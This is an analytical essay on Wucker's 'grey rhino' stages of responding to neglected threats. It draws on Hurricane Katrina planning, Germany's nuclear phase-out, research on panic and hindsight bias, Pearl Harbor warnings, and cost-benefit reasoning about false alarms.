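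The study best supports the explanation that voters reward money they receive themselves. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but relief spent on public works such as clearing debris did not, and almost all preparedness spending is of the public kind. The study gives little support to another explanation, that the benefits of preparedness come after the president has left office. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no more votes than the others. Relief spent in the last year before an election earned about as many votes as relief spread over three years, so voters weren't simply forgetting the earlier spending. The mayor's difficulty may therefore have less to do with the date of the next election than with how rarely preparedness money goes directly to voters.

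Gilens and colleagues reject the conclusion that voters don't want prevention, because Healy and Malhotra measured votes, not opinions. When Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, 69 per cent wanted the government to give prevention priority over relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. They also asked how likely people were to vote for hypothetical governors, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor about 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

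People may be more high-minded in surveys than at the polls, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found eleven state referendums between 1990 and 2022 that legislatures had put on the ballot and that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved nine of them, or 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent of all referendums put on the ballot by legislatures over a similar period. The sample is small, and legislatures may have waited until they expected to win, but these results are hard to reconcile with a public that doesn't care about prevention.

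Both studies can be right if voters like prevention but don't notice it. The survey told people what each governor had done, whereas a real voter may not know who paid for a storm drain. Some evidence in Healy and Malhotra's paper also points this way. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants for disaster preparation and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points more favourable to them in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since something else about those counties might explain it.

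If this is right, some muddling depends on a mistake about what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite a study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. A mayor who makes the same mistake can judge the flood risk correctly and still put off the levee. If she does build it, she may not bother to publicise it, and when it wins her no votes, that will seem to confirm her belief.

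### New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level behind levees, so water that comes over them stays in the city. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government began a larger programme of levees and other flood protection there, due to be finished in 1978. The date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina arrived in August 2005. This was muddling rather than denial, because the government recognised the danger and started work on it but had not finished forty years later.

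Fading memories may have contributed to the delay. The evidence of such fading is better for Katrina than for Betsy. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the two top priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters called hurricane protection the top concern. The two polls asked different questions, and some repairs may have been finished by then, so the true fall in concern was probably smaller. Still, it looks like the bias that Meyer and Kunreuther call amnesia.

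Emergency planning moved about as slowly. The best account is *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate homeland security committee's report on Katrina (2006). It draws on memos, slides and meeting notes from before the storm and interviews from after it. Hindsight may colour the interviews, but not the earlier documents. The chapter begins with Hurricane Georges, which veered away from New Orleans at the last moment in September 1998. A year later Louisiana's emergency planners met federal officials to work out what a direct hit would have done. They soon concluded that a slow-moving Category 3 hurricane, the middle of the five-point scale, would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

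In August 2000 Louisiana asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to pay for a hurricane plan for New Orleans, and FEMA didn't respond. A new FEMA director visited the following spring and was surprised that no federal plan existed. The proposal that followed in August 2001 included a forecast of up to 500,000 people trapped in flooded areas and as much as 17 feet of water in the city. In October FEMA paid a contractor 97,000 dollars to collect information. The project then moved in "starts and stops" because of budget problems, arguments over its scope and the transfer of staff to homeland security after the attacks of 11 September. In June 2003, with the plan still unwritten, FEMA described a major hurricane there in its slides as "a disaster of cataclysmic proportion".

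By the test above, FEMA was muddling rather than in denial. Its silence in 2000 could be read as denial, though nothing in the committee's account shows anyone at the agency disputing the danger. Eric Tolbert, its former director of response, told the committee that emergency managers had all known about it for years. The evidence is clearer from 2001 on, because FEMA acknowledged in its documents a loss on the scale the experts expected, while its spending stayed tiny.

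Money for a proper exercise arrived in March 2004, and FEMA and Louisiana had to spend it by the end of September. Planners normally write a plan and then test it, but they didn't have time, so they ran the exercise first and used it to write the plan. For a week in July, more than 300 officials worked through a scenario in which a Category 3 storm called Hurricane Pam flooded New Orleans and killed 67,000 people. By 6 August they had a 120-page draft plan.

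The exercise left out the evacuation of the city before the storm, and accounts of why differ. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) quotes Senator Susan Collins as saying that the states had wanted to simulate an evacuation from a storm that breached the levees, but simulated a milder storm with no evacuation after FEMA cut the budget. FEMA witnesses told the Senate committee that earlier studies and plans already covered evacuation and that the money would be better spent on the aftermath. One of them recalled that the state "felt that they had that segment in hand".

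If Louisiana really believed that its evacuation planning was finished, that was the closest thing to denial in the record. A federal study had found in 2002 that about 100,000 people in greater New Orleans had no transport of their own. The state didn't doubt that the hurricane would come, but it would have overrated its readiness and so underrated the remaining danger. It's also possible that nobody believed the planning was finished, since officials with a tight budget have a reason to say so anyway. In that case, dropping the topic was further muddling.

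The follow-up workshop planned for September 2004 did not take place because FEMA couldn't find $15,000 for the participants' travel. The Senate committee thought Louisiana should have considered paying the travel costs itself. Both the state and the federal government, which would have to pay for much of the damage, had far more than that at stake. This is the case of the two towns, where either would gain by paying but each leaves it to the other.

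FEMA officials blamed the Department of Homeland Security, which had absorbed the agency in 2003 and, they complained, "taxed" its budget. The department focused on terrorism. Only two of more than 200 homeland security exercises in 2004 were hurricane drills, according to PBS (2006). Healy and Malhotra found a similar shift in federal money. Preparedness spending, excluding grants to fire departments that were mostly meant for terrorism, fell from 1.59 dollars per person before the 2000 election to 53 cents before the 2004 one. Terrorism was a real danger, so some of the delay may have been a defensible choice between threats, but that doesn't excuse the delay over 15,000 dollars.

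The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 got the planning moving again. Michael Brown, then FEMA's director, came back from Asia "obsessed with catastrophic events", according to Tolbert, who told him that a hurricane in New Orleans might kill more people than the tsunami had. Brown backed more planning, but the next workshop didn't take place until late July 2005. Its participants wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position fifty hours before a storm came ashore. One FEMA official thought the city would need 5,000 buses a day. The city's emergency chief reported that it had reserved buses but didn't have enough qualified drivers, and the notes describe planning for transport as "less than 10% done".

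The exercise did some good. Tolbert and the head of the firm that ran it both said that the response to Katrina would have been worse without it, though both had worked on it. Search teams followed its idea of taking people from flooded streets to high ground and then on to medical stations. They got people to high ground, but many then waited for days without food or water because no buses came. Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people, so Pam's forecast of deaths was far too high. Its participants were right about the buses, which no level of government had arranged. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan to FEMA on 27 August, two days before the storm reached the coast.

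## Diagnosis, panic and action as the danger comes near

The draft transport plan for New Orleans came too late, but the people writing it were working out how many buses and drivers the city would need and where to find them. Wucker calls this kind of work diagnosis, the third of her five stages, which comes before panic and action.

### What each stage looks like

In *Meet the Gray Rhino*, the opening chapter of her book, Wucker writes that diagnosis begins when people see that muddling isn't enough and try to gain control of the situation. They look for the causes of the threat and the right remedy. An outsider can recognise this stage by what an institution is trying to find out. For example, a muddling council asks its inspectors again whether a bridge is in bad condition, while a council at the diagnosis stage accepts that it is, has a list of priced remedies and has set a date for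 choosing one.

For Wucker, panic begins when the crisis is at hand. Fear rarely shows up in a council's records, so haste is a more practical sign. An institution is panicking if an imminent disaster, or a recent one elsewhere, pushes it to decide much faster than usual without comparing the alternatives. Speed alone isn't enough, since a fire brigade moves faster than any council but is following a drill.

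Action means that the institution has begun work on a scale that matches the loss it admits. Wucker doesn't require this to happen in time. She describes the final stage as "action or a trampling, or sometimes both", and her example of acting late is the Netherlands. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed nearly 2,000 people there, the country began building defences against a once-in-ten-thousand-years storm, which has about a 1 per cent chance of arriving in any given century. The Dutch acted too late for the 1953 flood but early for later ones, so whether action against a recurring danger counts as late depends on which disaster it is measured from.

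### When diagnosis becomes delay

A study is worth paying for if its result could change what people do. Suppose the inspectors can't tell whether new girders, at a cost of 20, would make the bridge safe, or whether the council must replace the whole bridge for 100. They think the two possibilities are equally likely. A collapse would cost 500 and has a 7 per cent chance of happening each year, or about even odds over ten years.

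If the council has to choose now, the only safe choice is a new bridge for 100. If it first spends 1 on a year-long study that settles the question, it can expect to pay 60 for the work, the average of 20 and 100. The study saves 39 after its fee, while the year's wait costs 35 in expected damage, so the study is only just worth doing. A second study that confirmed the first would cost another 36 and save nothing. Even the first study would be a mistake if the yearly chance of collapse were above about 8 per cent, because the expected damage from waiting would exceed the 39 saved.

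A council that intends to act on the study's findings will also try to reduce the risk in the meantime. If closing a lane to lorries halves the chance of collapse, the expected damage during the study falls from 35 to 17.5. A council that studies the bridge for a year without restricting lorries is probably muddling rather than diagnosing.

Wucker writes that diagnosis often turns into squabbles over the right response. Mats Larsson, in his review of Wucker, adds that diagnosis can itself become a delaying tactic. Wucker's main example is Syria. In her World Economic Forum article she blames disagreement over the fate of President Bashar al-Assad for prolonging the muddling phase of the refugee crisis, which turned to panic as millions of people sought safety in Europe and elsewhere. But governments disagreed about Assad largely because they wanted different outcomes, and no study could have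 settled that. Wucker partly conceded the point when she advised Jaye's readers to concentrate on problems where people broadly agree on the remedy. A long argument may therefore reflect conflicting interests, and if so, a better diagnosis won't end it.

### Why panic produces more action and worse decisions

Muddling and panicking officials both believe in the threat, so they differ mainly in how fast they respond and how well their response suits the danger.

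| | Belief in the threat | Speed of response | Fit of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Denial** | They reject it or put the loss far too low | They don't respond | There is nothing to judge |
| **Muddling** | They put it about right | Slow, with deadlines that keep moving | Often the right kind, but much too small |
| **Panic** | They accept it and may exaggerate it | Days or weeks | Often large, but aimed at whatever is most visible or easiest to do |

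Panic makes action more likely because it releases money and authority. Wucker describes a paradox in which leaders can't get the resources to act while a threat is far off, and by the time they can, the cost is astronomical. FEMA's planning for New Orleans, for example, sped up only after the Indian Ocean tsunami frightened the agency's director.

Panic also makes a good choice less likely, because by then there is less time to compare options and some are no longer available. Larsson notes that people may freeze before they act, as Wucker's tourists do in front of the rhino.

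Suppose, for illustration, that in an ordinary year a council has a 10 per cent chance of approving a planned repair that removes 90 per cent of the danger. After a scare, it has an 80 per cent chance of approving a hasty repair that removes 40 per cent. On average, the council's repairs would remove 9 per cent of the danger in an ordinary year and 32 per cent after a scare, over three times as much. A planned repair would still be far better if the council could be relied on to approve it.

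The comparison changes if the hasty measure can itself do harm. Wucker tends to play this down. She told Jaye that the worst response to a charging rhino is to do nothing, because even a wrong decision may shake things up, and she gave the example of New Coke. Coca-Cola changed its recipe because it was losing market share, and customers hated the result. The company brought the old drink back as Coca-Cola Classic and ended up with a larger share than when it launched New Coke. But Coca-Cola had hardly panicked, since it had spent time on focus groups, and it could undo its mistake by going back to the old recipe. A government that evacuates a city along the wrong road can't do the same. Wucker is more cautious in her own chapter, where she says that doing nothing is "seldom the best option" and that it is sometimes right to let the trampling happen.

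### Do people really panic?

Sociologists have looked for panic in disasters for decades and found very little. In *The Sociology of Panic*, Quarantelli (2001) writes that the word commonly means either extreme, groundless fear or flight in which people abandon ordinary social rules, such as parents leaving young children behind to save themselves. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, concluded that panic flight is very rare even where one might expect it.

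One of his examples is a Swedish radio programme that presented a fictitious accident at a nuclear plant as news, with radioactive clouds drifting over the south of the country. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic. Researchers who surveyed the audience found that fewer than 10 per cent had believed the story at all, fewer than 1 per cent had done anything about it, and nobody had fled.

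People also behave better than expected when the danger is real. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, describes a 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky that killed 165 people. About 1,200 people were in a room with three exits. They queued calmly until smoke and flames came in, when some began to scream, push and climb over tables. Clarke thinks that panic probably caused none of the deaths and that more people would have escaped if they had felt urgency sooner.

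Clarke admits that nobody has surveyed all disasters, so he can't prove statistically that panic is rare. He relies partly on Quarantelli, who told him that nearly 700 field studies had turned up only "a very few marginal instances". Clarke (2003), in *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events*, qualifies the finding with "at least in the United States". Aguirre (2025), in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, agrees that panic flight is rare in disasters but, unlike Quarantelli and Clarke, would keep the concept. He cites soldiers fleeing a battlefield, mass hysteria and moral panics, and would rather compare the different kinds of panic.

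Most of this research concerns people escaping from danger within minutes or hours, so it doesn't directly test Wucker's claim, which is mainly about leaders. Clarke and Chess come closer in *Elites and Panic* (2008), where they propose that elites can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. They illustrate this partly with their own research on the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

Fear of public panic can delay a response. Clarke writes that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, utility representatives didn't tell the public, or even government officials, how serious the situation was, because they wanted to limit "panic and concern". If people rarely panic, officials who hold back a warning for this reason gain little and may leave others without enough time to escape. This fear can cause muddling long before Wucker's fourth stage.

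Reason's *The Swine Flu Panic That Wasn't* applies Clarke and Chess's idea of elites causing panic to governments and media that spread alarm about swine flu while the public stayed fairly calm. Zookeepers in Kabul even quarantined the only pig in Afghanistan.

Wucker's panic stage is closest to the case in which officials themselves panic, and the evidence for that case is thin. Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive". It rests on examples, and bad decisions that officials made in a hurry are easy to find. Showing that panic made those decisions worse would require comparing them with similar decisions that officials had time to consider.

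If the stage describes only officials, the claim is only that institutions choose badly when they have little time and no prepared options. Fear may make their choices worse, but it isn't needed to explain them, and the people in the supper club were frightened and still mostly behaved sensibly. "Haste" would be a more accurate name for the stage than "panic". That name also fits Wucker's own view that people's responses in this stage depend on how much they have prepared.

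### Germany's reactors after Fukushima

Germany's decision to close its nuclear reactors in 2011 is often cited as a panic, and economists have estimated its cost. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) describes the German response to the Fukushima accident in Japan, which began on 11 March. About 250,000 people protested across Germany over the next days and weeks. Angela Merkel's government almost immediately suspended its plans to extend the lives of existing reactors and took eight older ones offline for testing. By May it had decided to close those eight for good and the other nine in steps by 2022.

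To estimate the cost, the three economists had to work out what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, fuel prices, weather and other conditions, and used it to predict each power plant's output with and without the closures. They found that coal plants and net imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

The economists put the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out at about 12 billion dollars a year, over 70 per cent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. Their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), gives 1,100 excess deaths a year. According to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, pollution accounted for 8.7 billion dollars of the total, or roughly 8 million dollars per death.

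In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), Jarvis and the same co-authors lowered their estimate to 3 to 8 billion euros a year, still mostly from deaths. Even 8 billion euros was well short of 12 billion dollars at the exchange rates of the time. People still quote the figure of 1,100 deaths, but it comes from the earlier version and shouldn't be paired with the later costs.

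Germany's electricity statistics don't show the effect directly. Output from coal plants stayed roughly constant between 2010 and 2017, while renewable capacity more than doubled, from 52 to 112.5 gigawatts. The economists claim that coal output would have fallen if the reactors had kept running. This is plausible, since wind and solar power would then have replaced more coal, but it depends on the model. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) reports that the result held up when the economists varied the method, and that it persisted through 2019.

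The closures also removed some risk of a nuclear accident. Assuming an accident would cost 500 billion euros, closures costing 3 to 8 billion euros a year would be justified only if the reactors had a 0.6 to 1.6 per cent chance of causing one each year, or about one accident every 60 to 170 years. The three economists think policymakers would have to overestimate the danger significantly to conclude that the closures were justified. If an accident could cost several times as much, the chance needed would be correspondingly smaller, but the closures would still be hard to justify on these terms unless the reactors were much more dangerous than most estimates imply.

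Defenders of the decision can reply that Germany was going to leave nuclear power anyway. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that took office in 1998 spent two years negotiating a nuclear exit to be completed by 2022. Merkel's centre-right government, formed in 2009, pushed the last closure back into the 2030s. On this view, its hurried decision in 2011, after Fukushima, mostly restored the earlier plan.

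The reply affects how much of the harm one can blame on haste. Deschenes compares the closures with a scenario in which the reactors kept running after 2011. If the proper comparison is the older plan, some reactors would have closed during the same years anyway. For a reactor that closed in 2011 but would have closed in 2016 under the older plan, the extra coal burned in those five years is due to haste, and any burned later is due to the older plan. If the proper comparison is the policy in force on the day before the accident, all the extra coal burned until the 2030s is due to haste. The choice of comparison doesn't change the estimated deaths, only how responsibility for them is divided between the governments.

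The suspension in March was panic under the definition given earlier, because the government took eight reactors offline almost at once after an accident in another country. The decision in May is a weaker case. It was very fast for a change in energy policy, but the government had an existing plan to return to. The government also had some new information, because Fukushima had shown that a rich country with long experience of nuclear power could lose control of its reactors.

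In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of German residents supported the phase-out, which suggests that the decision was more than a moment of fright. Deschenes offers several possible reasons for this support, including an anti-nuclear movement that dates back to the 1970s and a lack of information about costs and benefits. A reactor accident is also easy to picture, while few people can connect a particular death from air pollution with a particular power station. The public may simply have placed a higher value on avoiding a nuclear disaster than the economists did.

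A reactor accident in Germany was improbable, so it was a grey swan rather than a grey rhino. Coal pollution is a better candidate for a grey rhino, because it was killing people every year while the public worried about reactors. On the economists' figures, Germany reduced a small risk of disaster by prolonging the harm from coal.

### Deciding in advance

Wucker's remedy for both delay and haste is to decide what to do before the crisis. She wants leaders to set up measures that trigger automatic responses, so that someone in denial can't block them. She models this on the warning systems for tornadoes, tsunamis and hurricanes, which detect the danger, sound an alarm and send people to shelters they already know about. In Sarder TV's *How do organizations keep from getting to panic mode?*, she advises creating a sense of urgency without making emotional decisions. According to the CFA Institute,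 she told financial analysts that panic can be useful if a firm already has rules and priorities to guide it.

The council would choose something to measure on the bridge, such as the width of a crack in the main girder. It might decide to close the bridge to lorries at 2 millimetres, and at 5 millimetres to close it to everyone and have the hospital station an ambulance across the river. It would set aside the money and name the engineer who can order the closure. Councillors are more likely to agree on these limits while the crack is 1 millimetre wide, because none of them knows who will be in office when it reaches 5.

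Such a rule will often look too cautious. If closing the bridge for a month costs 10 and a collapse costs 500, the council should close it whenever the chance of a collapse that month is above 2 per cent. At that threshold, 49 out of 50 closures would prove unnecessary. A mayor who has closed the bridge unnecessarily three times will be tempted to change the rule, so it helps if changing it requires a public vote.

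A trigger is also useless without the means to respond. New Orleans planners had set a deadline of fifty hours before a storm came ashore, the kind of trigger Wucker recommends, but no level of government had arranged the buses.

Larsson likes the idea of automatic responses but warns that they can be hard to build from past experience. A rule based on the width of a crack doesn't cover a barge hitting the bridge. A plan made calmly can also be bad. If Jarvis and colleagues are right, Germany's older exit plan would have had much the same defect as the decision of 2011, because it too closed reactors while coal plants were still running. A better rule might have been for Germany to test its reactors for a fixed period after a serious accident abroad, reopen those that passed, and close coal plants first if it wanted to reduce deaths.

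### Do the stages come in order?

Wucker describes the stages as a continuum that begins with denial and, "if we are lucky", progresses to action. Some of this order follows from the definitions, since panic requires a disaster close at hand and the sequence ends when people act or the disaster strikes. Only the claim that denial comes before muddling and muddling before diagnosis could turn out to be wrong.

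Kübler-Ross's stages of grief, which Wucker used as her model, offer limited support. Kübler-Ross based them on interviews with dying patients, and others later applied them to the bereaved. Maciejewski and colleagues (2007), in *An Empirical Examination of the Stage Theory of Grief*, tested a version of the theory on 233 bereaved people in Connecticut. They measured disbelief, yearning, anger, depression and acceptance over the two years after a death. The five feelings peaked in the order the theory predicts, but acceptance was the most common throughout, even in the early months, and yearning was more common than disbelief. People felt several of these at once, and the order of the average peaks doesn't show that any one person went through the stages in turn.

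Even a well-supported theory of grief might not apply to threats, because a bereaved person can't undo a death but a council can still repair a failing bridge. Wucker's stages also match Kübler-Ross's only loosely. Both lists begin with denial, and Wucker compares diagnosis to bargaining, but muddling has little in common with anger, or panic with depression.

The cases don't follow the order closely either. FEMA ran its hurricane exercise, let the follow-up lapse and later resumed planning, so it went from diagnosis back to muddling and then to diagnosis again. Germany had a plan to close its reactors a decade before anything that could be called a panic.

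Wucker's own chapter describes a case in which people may have moved backwards, from seeing a danger to denying it. The World Economic Forum surveys business and political leaders about global risks each year. Its 2007 report ranked a collapse in asset prices as the most severe risk, and the next report warned of a major financial collapse. But when the Forum released that report in January 2008, business leaders at Davos rejected it. Wucker describes this as refusing to recognise what they themselves had predicted, though the people who objected may not have been the ones who answered the survey.

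Larsson complains, fairly, that Wucker never gives strong reasons for her framework and that her later chapters consist largely of loosely connected stories. A researcher could test the order of her stages by choosing a set of threats before anyone knows how they will turn out, and using documents to date each stage. Denial, muddling and diagnosis can come in six different orders, so Wucker's would appear in about a sixth of cases by chance. If it appeared in most of them, that would be evidence for a sequence. Her own examples can't provide that evidence, because she chose them to illustrate the stages.

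Wucker doesn't always treat the stages as a strict sequence. In the World Economic Forum article, she places the migration crisis in muddling, diagnosis and panic at the same time. She also told Jaye that the people involved in the 2008 financial crisis, including subprime borrowers, crooked lenders and policymakers, would each define the grey rhino differently and be at a different stage. The stages are therefore more useful for choosing a remedy than for predicting what comes next. A borrower who didn't believe that house prices could fall needed better information, while a regulator who recognised that risk needed the authority or courage to act. The crooked lender doesn't fit any stage, because he may have understood the danger and profited from it.

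## Telling a grey rhino from a false alarm before the event

Wucker's stages assume that the threat is real. A council that files away the inspectors' report on the girders is in denial if the inspectors are right, but has sensibly saved its money if they mistook a stain for rust. When it files the report, nobody may know which is true.

Critics can therefore object that "grey rhino" is mostly a name for disasters that have already happened. Books rarely cover threats that came to nothing, so Wucker's examples are a selected sample, and hindsight makes the warnings in them look clearer than they were. This objection applies fully to Enron and the General Motors ignition switch, but only partly to Argentina, because Wucker reported on the proposed write-off months before the default.

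### Judging with the outcome in mind

Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in students at Israeli universities (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper). Each student read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The war had four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups each read it with an extra sentence that gave a different ending as fact, so three of the four read a false one. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been in light of the passage.

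Students who didn't know the ending put the probability of a British victory at 34 per cent on average, and those who believed it had happened put it at 57 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the estimate rose from 21 to 38 per cent. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy patients. In all 24 comparisons, students who had been told of an ending thought it more probable, by 10.8 percentage points on average. They also judged the facts differently. Students rated the relevance of British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses at 5.8 on a seven-point scale if they thought the British had won, and at 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had.

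Fischhoff admitted that some of this could be legitimate learning, since a Gurkha victory is some evidence that Gurkhas were hard to beat. So he told 80 more students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated it 9.2 points higher than students who didn't know. Another 94 guessed the answers of students elsewhere who hadn't known the ending, and those of the 94 who had been told an ending overestimated its rating by 8.7 points. Anyone who writes that a board of directors should have seen a danger is making a similar guess about what people thought before they knew the outcome.

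In these experiments, people gave an outcome roughly double the odds once they believed it had happened. An effect of that size would make a danger that looked 35 per cent likely beforehand seem slightly more likely than not, but it wouldn't make a remote possibility seem nearly certain. Hindsight can therefore make a borderline case appear to meet Wucker's threshold, but it can't account for all of her cases.

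Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three, all published since 2021. With 890 people, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in which students tried to ignore the ending, and found a clear bias of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, although pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. Pinto reported the other failure in 2024, but its result is worded almost exactly like Seda's and it may be the same experiment.

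Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), cites evidence of the bias in many other settings, including medical diagnosis and court cases, so the doubt is more about how large the bias is than whether it exists. He also reports that warning people about it has no discernible effect, so even a careful author can't simply correct for it.

### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

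Fischhoff's work owed a lot to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of why Japan's attack on 7 December 1941 surprised the United States. Wohlstetter worked at RAND, an American research institute, whose *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) sums up her explanation as a failure to see the signals amid the noise. A signal is a clue that points to the danger that is coming. Noise is everything else that arrives with it, including convincing clues to the wrong danger.

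In January 1941 the American ambassador in Tokyo passed on a rumour that Japan was planning a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, and that autumn codebreakers read a Japanese request for the positions of ships in the harbour. But Japan was collecting information about other ports too, and much of the intelligence pointed to South-East Asia. On 27 November the US Navy warned its Pacific commanders to expect a Japanese move within days, and named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as possible targets. Wohlstetter wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event, but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" before it.

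Clarke and Eddy's 2017 book *Warnings* draws a useful distinction between strategic warning, which identifies an enemy's intention, and tactical warning, which identifies when, where and how he will attack. Richard Clarke, the White House's counter-terrorism chief before the attacks of 11 September 2001, says that he and others had given strategic warning of al-Qaeda by 2001 but never achieved tactical warning. The United States was in a similar position in November 1941, when war with Japan was a visible and probable threat but an air raid on Hawaii was one possibility among several.

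The strategic warning still justified precautions that didn't depend on knowing the target, such as having every Pacific base search the surrounding sea. Wohlstetter advised accepting uncertainty and making plans that work despite it.

### What an alarm is worth

Even a good expert's warning may be more likely false than true if few of the dangers that experts assess are real. Suppose experts assess 1,000 possible dangers, of which 5 per cent are real, meaning they will end in disaster if nobody acts. If the experts sound an alarm for 90 per cent of the real dangers and 20 per cent of the others, they will raise 45 true alarms and 190 false ones.

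| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| **No alarm** | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 235 alarms, 45 are true, so an alarm means about a 19 per cent chance of disaster. But someone who studies only the 50 disasters will find that experts had warned of 90 per cent of them, and may well conclude that experts are nearly always right. The 190 false alarms don't appear in that study at all. (These figures are invented, and nobody has a list of all the warnings ever given from which to calculate the real ones.)

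The alarm still raises the estimated chance of disaster almost fourfold, from 5 to 19 per cent, while silence lowers it to less than 1 per cent. A second expert who independently reaches the same conclusion raises it to just over 50 per cent, but if she is only repeating the first, it stays at 19 per cent. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a mathematical treatment of Pearl Harbor, allows for this by distinguishing independent signals from correlated ones. It also treats the timing of a warning as a decision, since an analyst who waits for more signals may learn more but leave her superiors less time to respond.

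A warning is much weaker evidence if it comes from whichever expert happened to be alarmed. Clarke's essay in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* begins with the observation that investigations after disasters often find an expert who saw them coming. One reader, Ralph Gonzalez, replied that he could start a blog for every major city, predict an economic slump in each, and be right about a few. If ten experts assess each danger independently with the error rates above, at least one of them will raise a false alarm for 89 per cent of the harmless ones. A warning from at least one expert would then raise the probability that a danger is real only from 5 to about 5.6 per cent. Investigators would find an ignored expert behind practically every disaster but learn almost nothing from it.

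It also matters whether the experts would have been worried anyway. In *Book review* (2018), a critique of *Warnings*, the professional investor Bayesian Investor complains that he would expect experts to call pandemic precautions inadequate however good they were. He was right that such complaints are weak evidence, but COVID-19 still arrived two years later.

Successful warnings distort the sample too. If governments heed 30 of the 45 true alarms and prevent those disasters, 20 disasters remain. Experts had warned of 15 of them, and governments had ignored every warning. An investigator who looked only at disasters would conclude that governments always ignore warnings, although they had acted on two-thirds of the true alarms.

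### Acting on a threat that probably isn't real

A 19 per cent chance of disaster can be enough to act on. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the loss it would prevent on average, which is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the loss and by the share of the risk the precaution removes. If a disaster would cost 1,000, and a precaution costing 50 would halve the risk, the precaution is worth buying whenever the probability is above 10 per cent. It would save 25 on average before the alarm, when the probability is 5 per cent, and 95 after it, so it is worth buying only after the alarm.

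Taking the precaution against all 1,000 dangers would cost 50,000 and save 25,000. Taking it only after an alarm would cost 11,750 and save 22,500, even though four alarms in five are false. A council that ignored an alarm because the disaster probably wouldn't happen would therefore be making the wrong decision, even though it was right about the probability. A threat can also be 90 per cent likely and not worth acting on, if the only precaution costs 50 and removes 5 per cent of the risk.

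The definition of a grey rhino doesn't need "highly probable" to identify neglect, which already depends on probability, impact and the available remedies together. The phrase can also do harm if people read it as a condition for acting, because a threat often becomes highly probable only when it is close and the cheap remedies are gone. With a threshold of 50 per cent, a single expert's alarm would never make any of the 235 dangers a grey rhino. Yet 45 of them will end in disaster if nobody acts, and an author looking back could call all 45 grey rhinos because an expert's warning about each went unheeded.

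The definition of a grey rhino should still require high probability. Otherwise, anyone could turn a frivolous worry into a neglected threat by imagining a large enough loss. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of 1,000, but most warnings don't contain enough information to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. High probability also makes neglect easier to prove, since someone who ignores a likely disaster can't claim to have judged the odds differently. Grey rhinos are best treated as the most blatant kind of neglected threat, and decisions about what to do should rest on the cost-benefit rule rather than the label.

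The rule leaves out one harm of false alarms, which is that people who have sat through several may ignore the next warning. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist, points out that there really was a wolf in the story of the boy who cried wolf, and concludes that a warning's failure last time doesn't mean it will fail next time. That is true, but repeated false alarms are still a reason to doubt the person who raised them. People lose less trust if those who give warnings state a probability. An expert who says "one chance in five" isn't wrong when nothing happens, although he would be if nothing happened in fifty such cases.

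### Swine flu, the millennium bug and the ozone layer

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu strain that scientists linked to the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided about $135 million. Vaccination began in October and reached some 40 million people. The expected pandemic never came, and in December the government stopped the program after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, which struck about one extra person for every 100,000 vaccinated.

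This was a false alarm in the strict sense, because the outbreak had died out on the base months before anyone received the vaccine. Ordering the vaccine could still have been sensible. If a pandemic would have cost 10 billion dollars and vaccination would have halved the loss, spending 135 million made sense at any probability above 2.7 per cent. The decision to start vaccinating in October was weaker. The southern hemisphere's winter had passed without the virus, so a pandemic had become less likely, and the government could have stored the vaccine until a case appeared.

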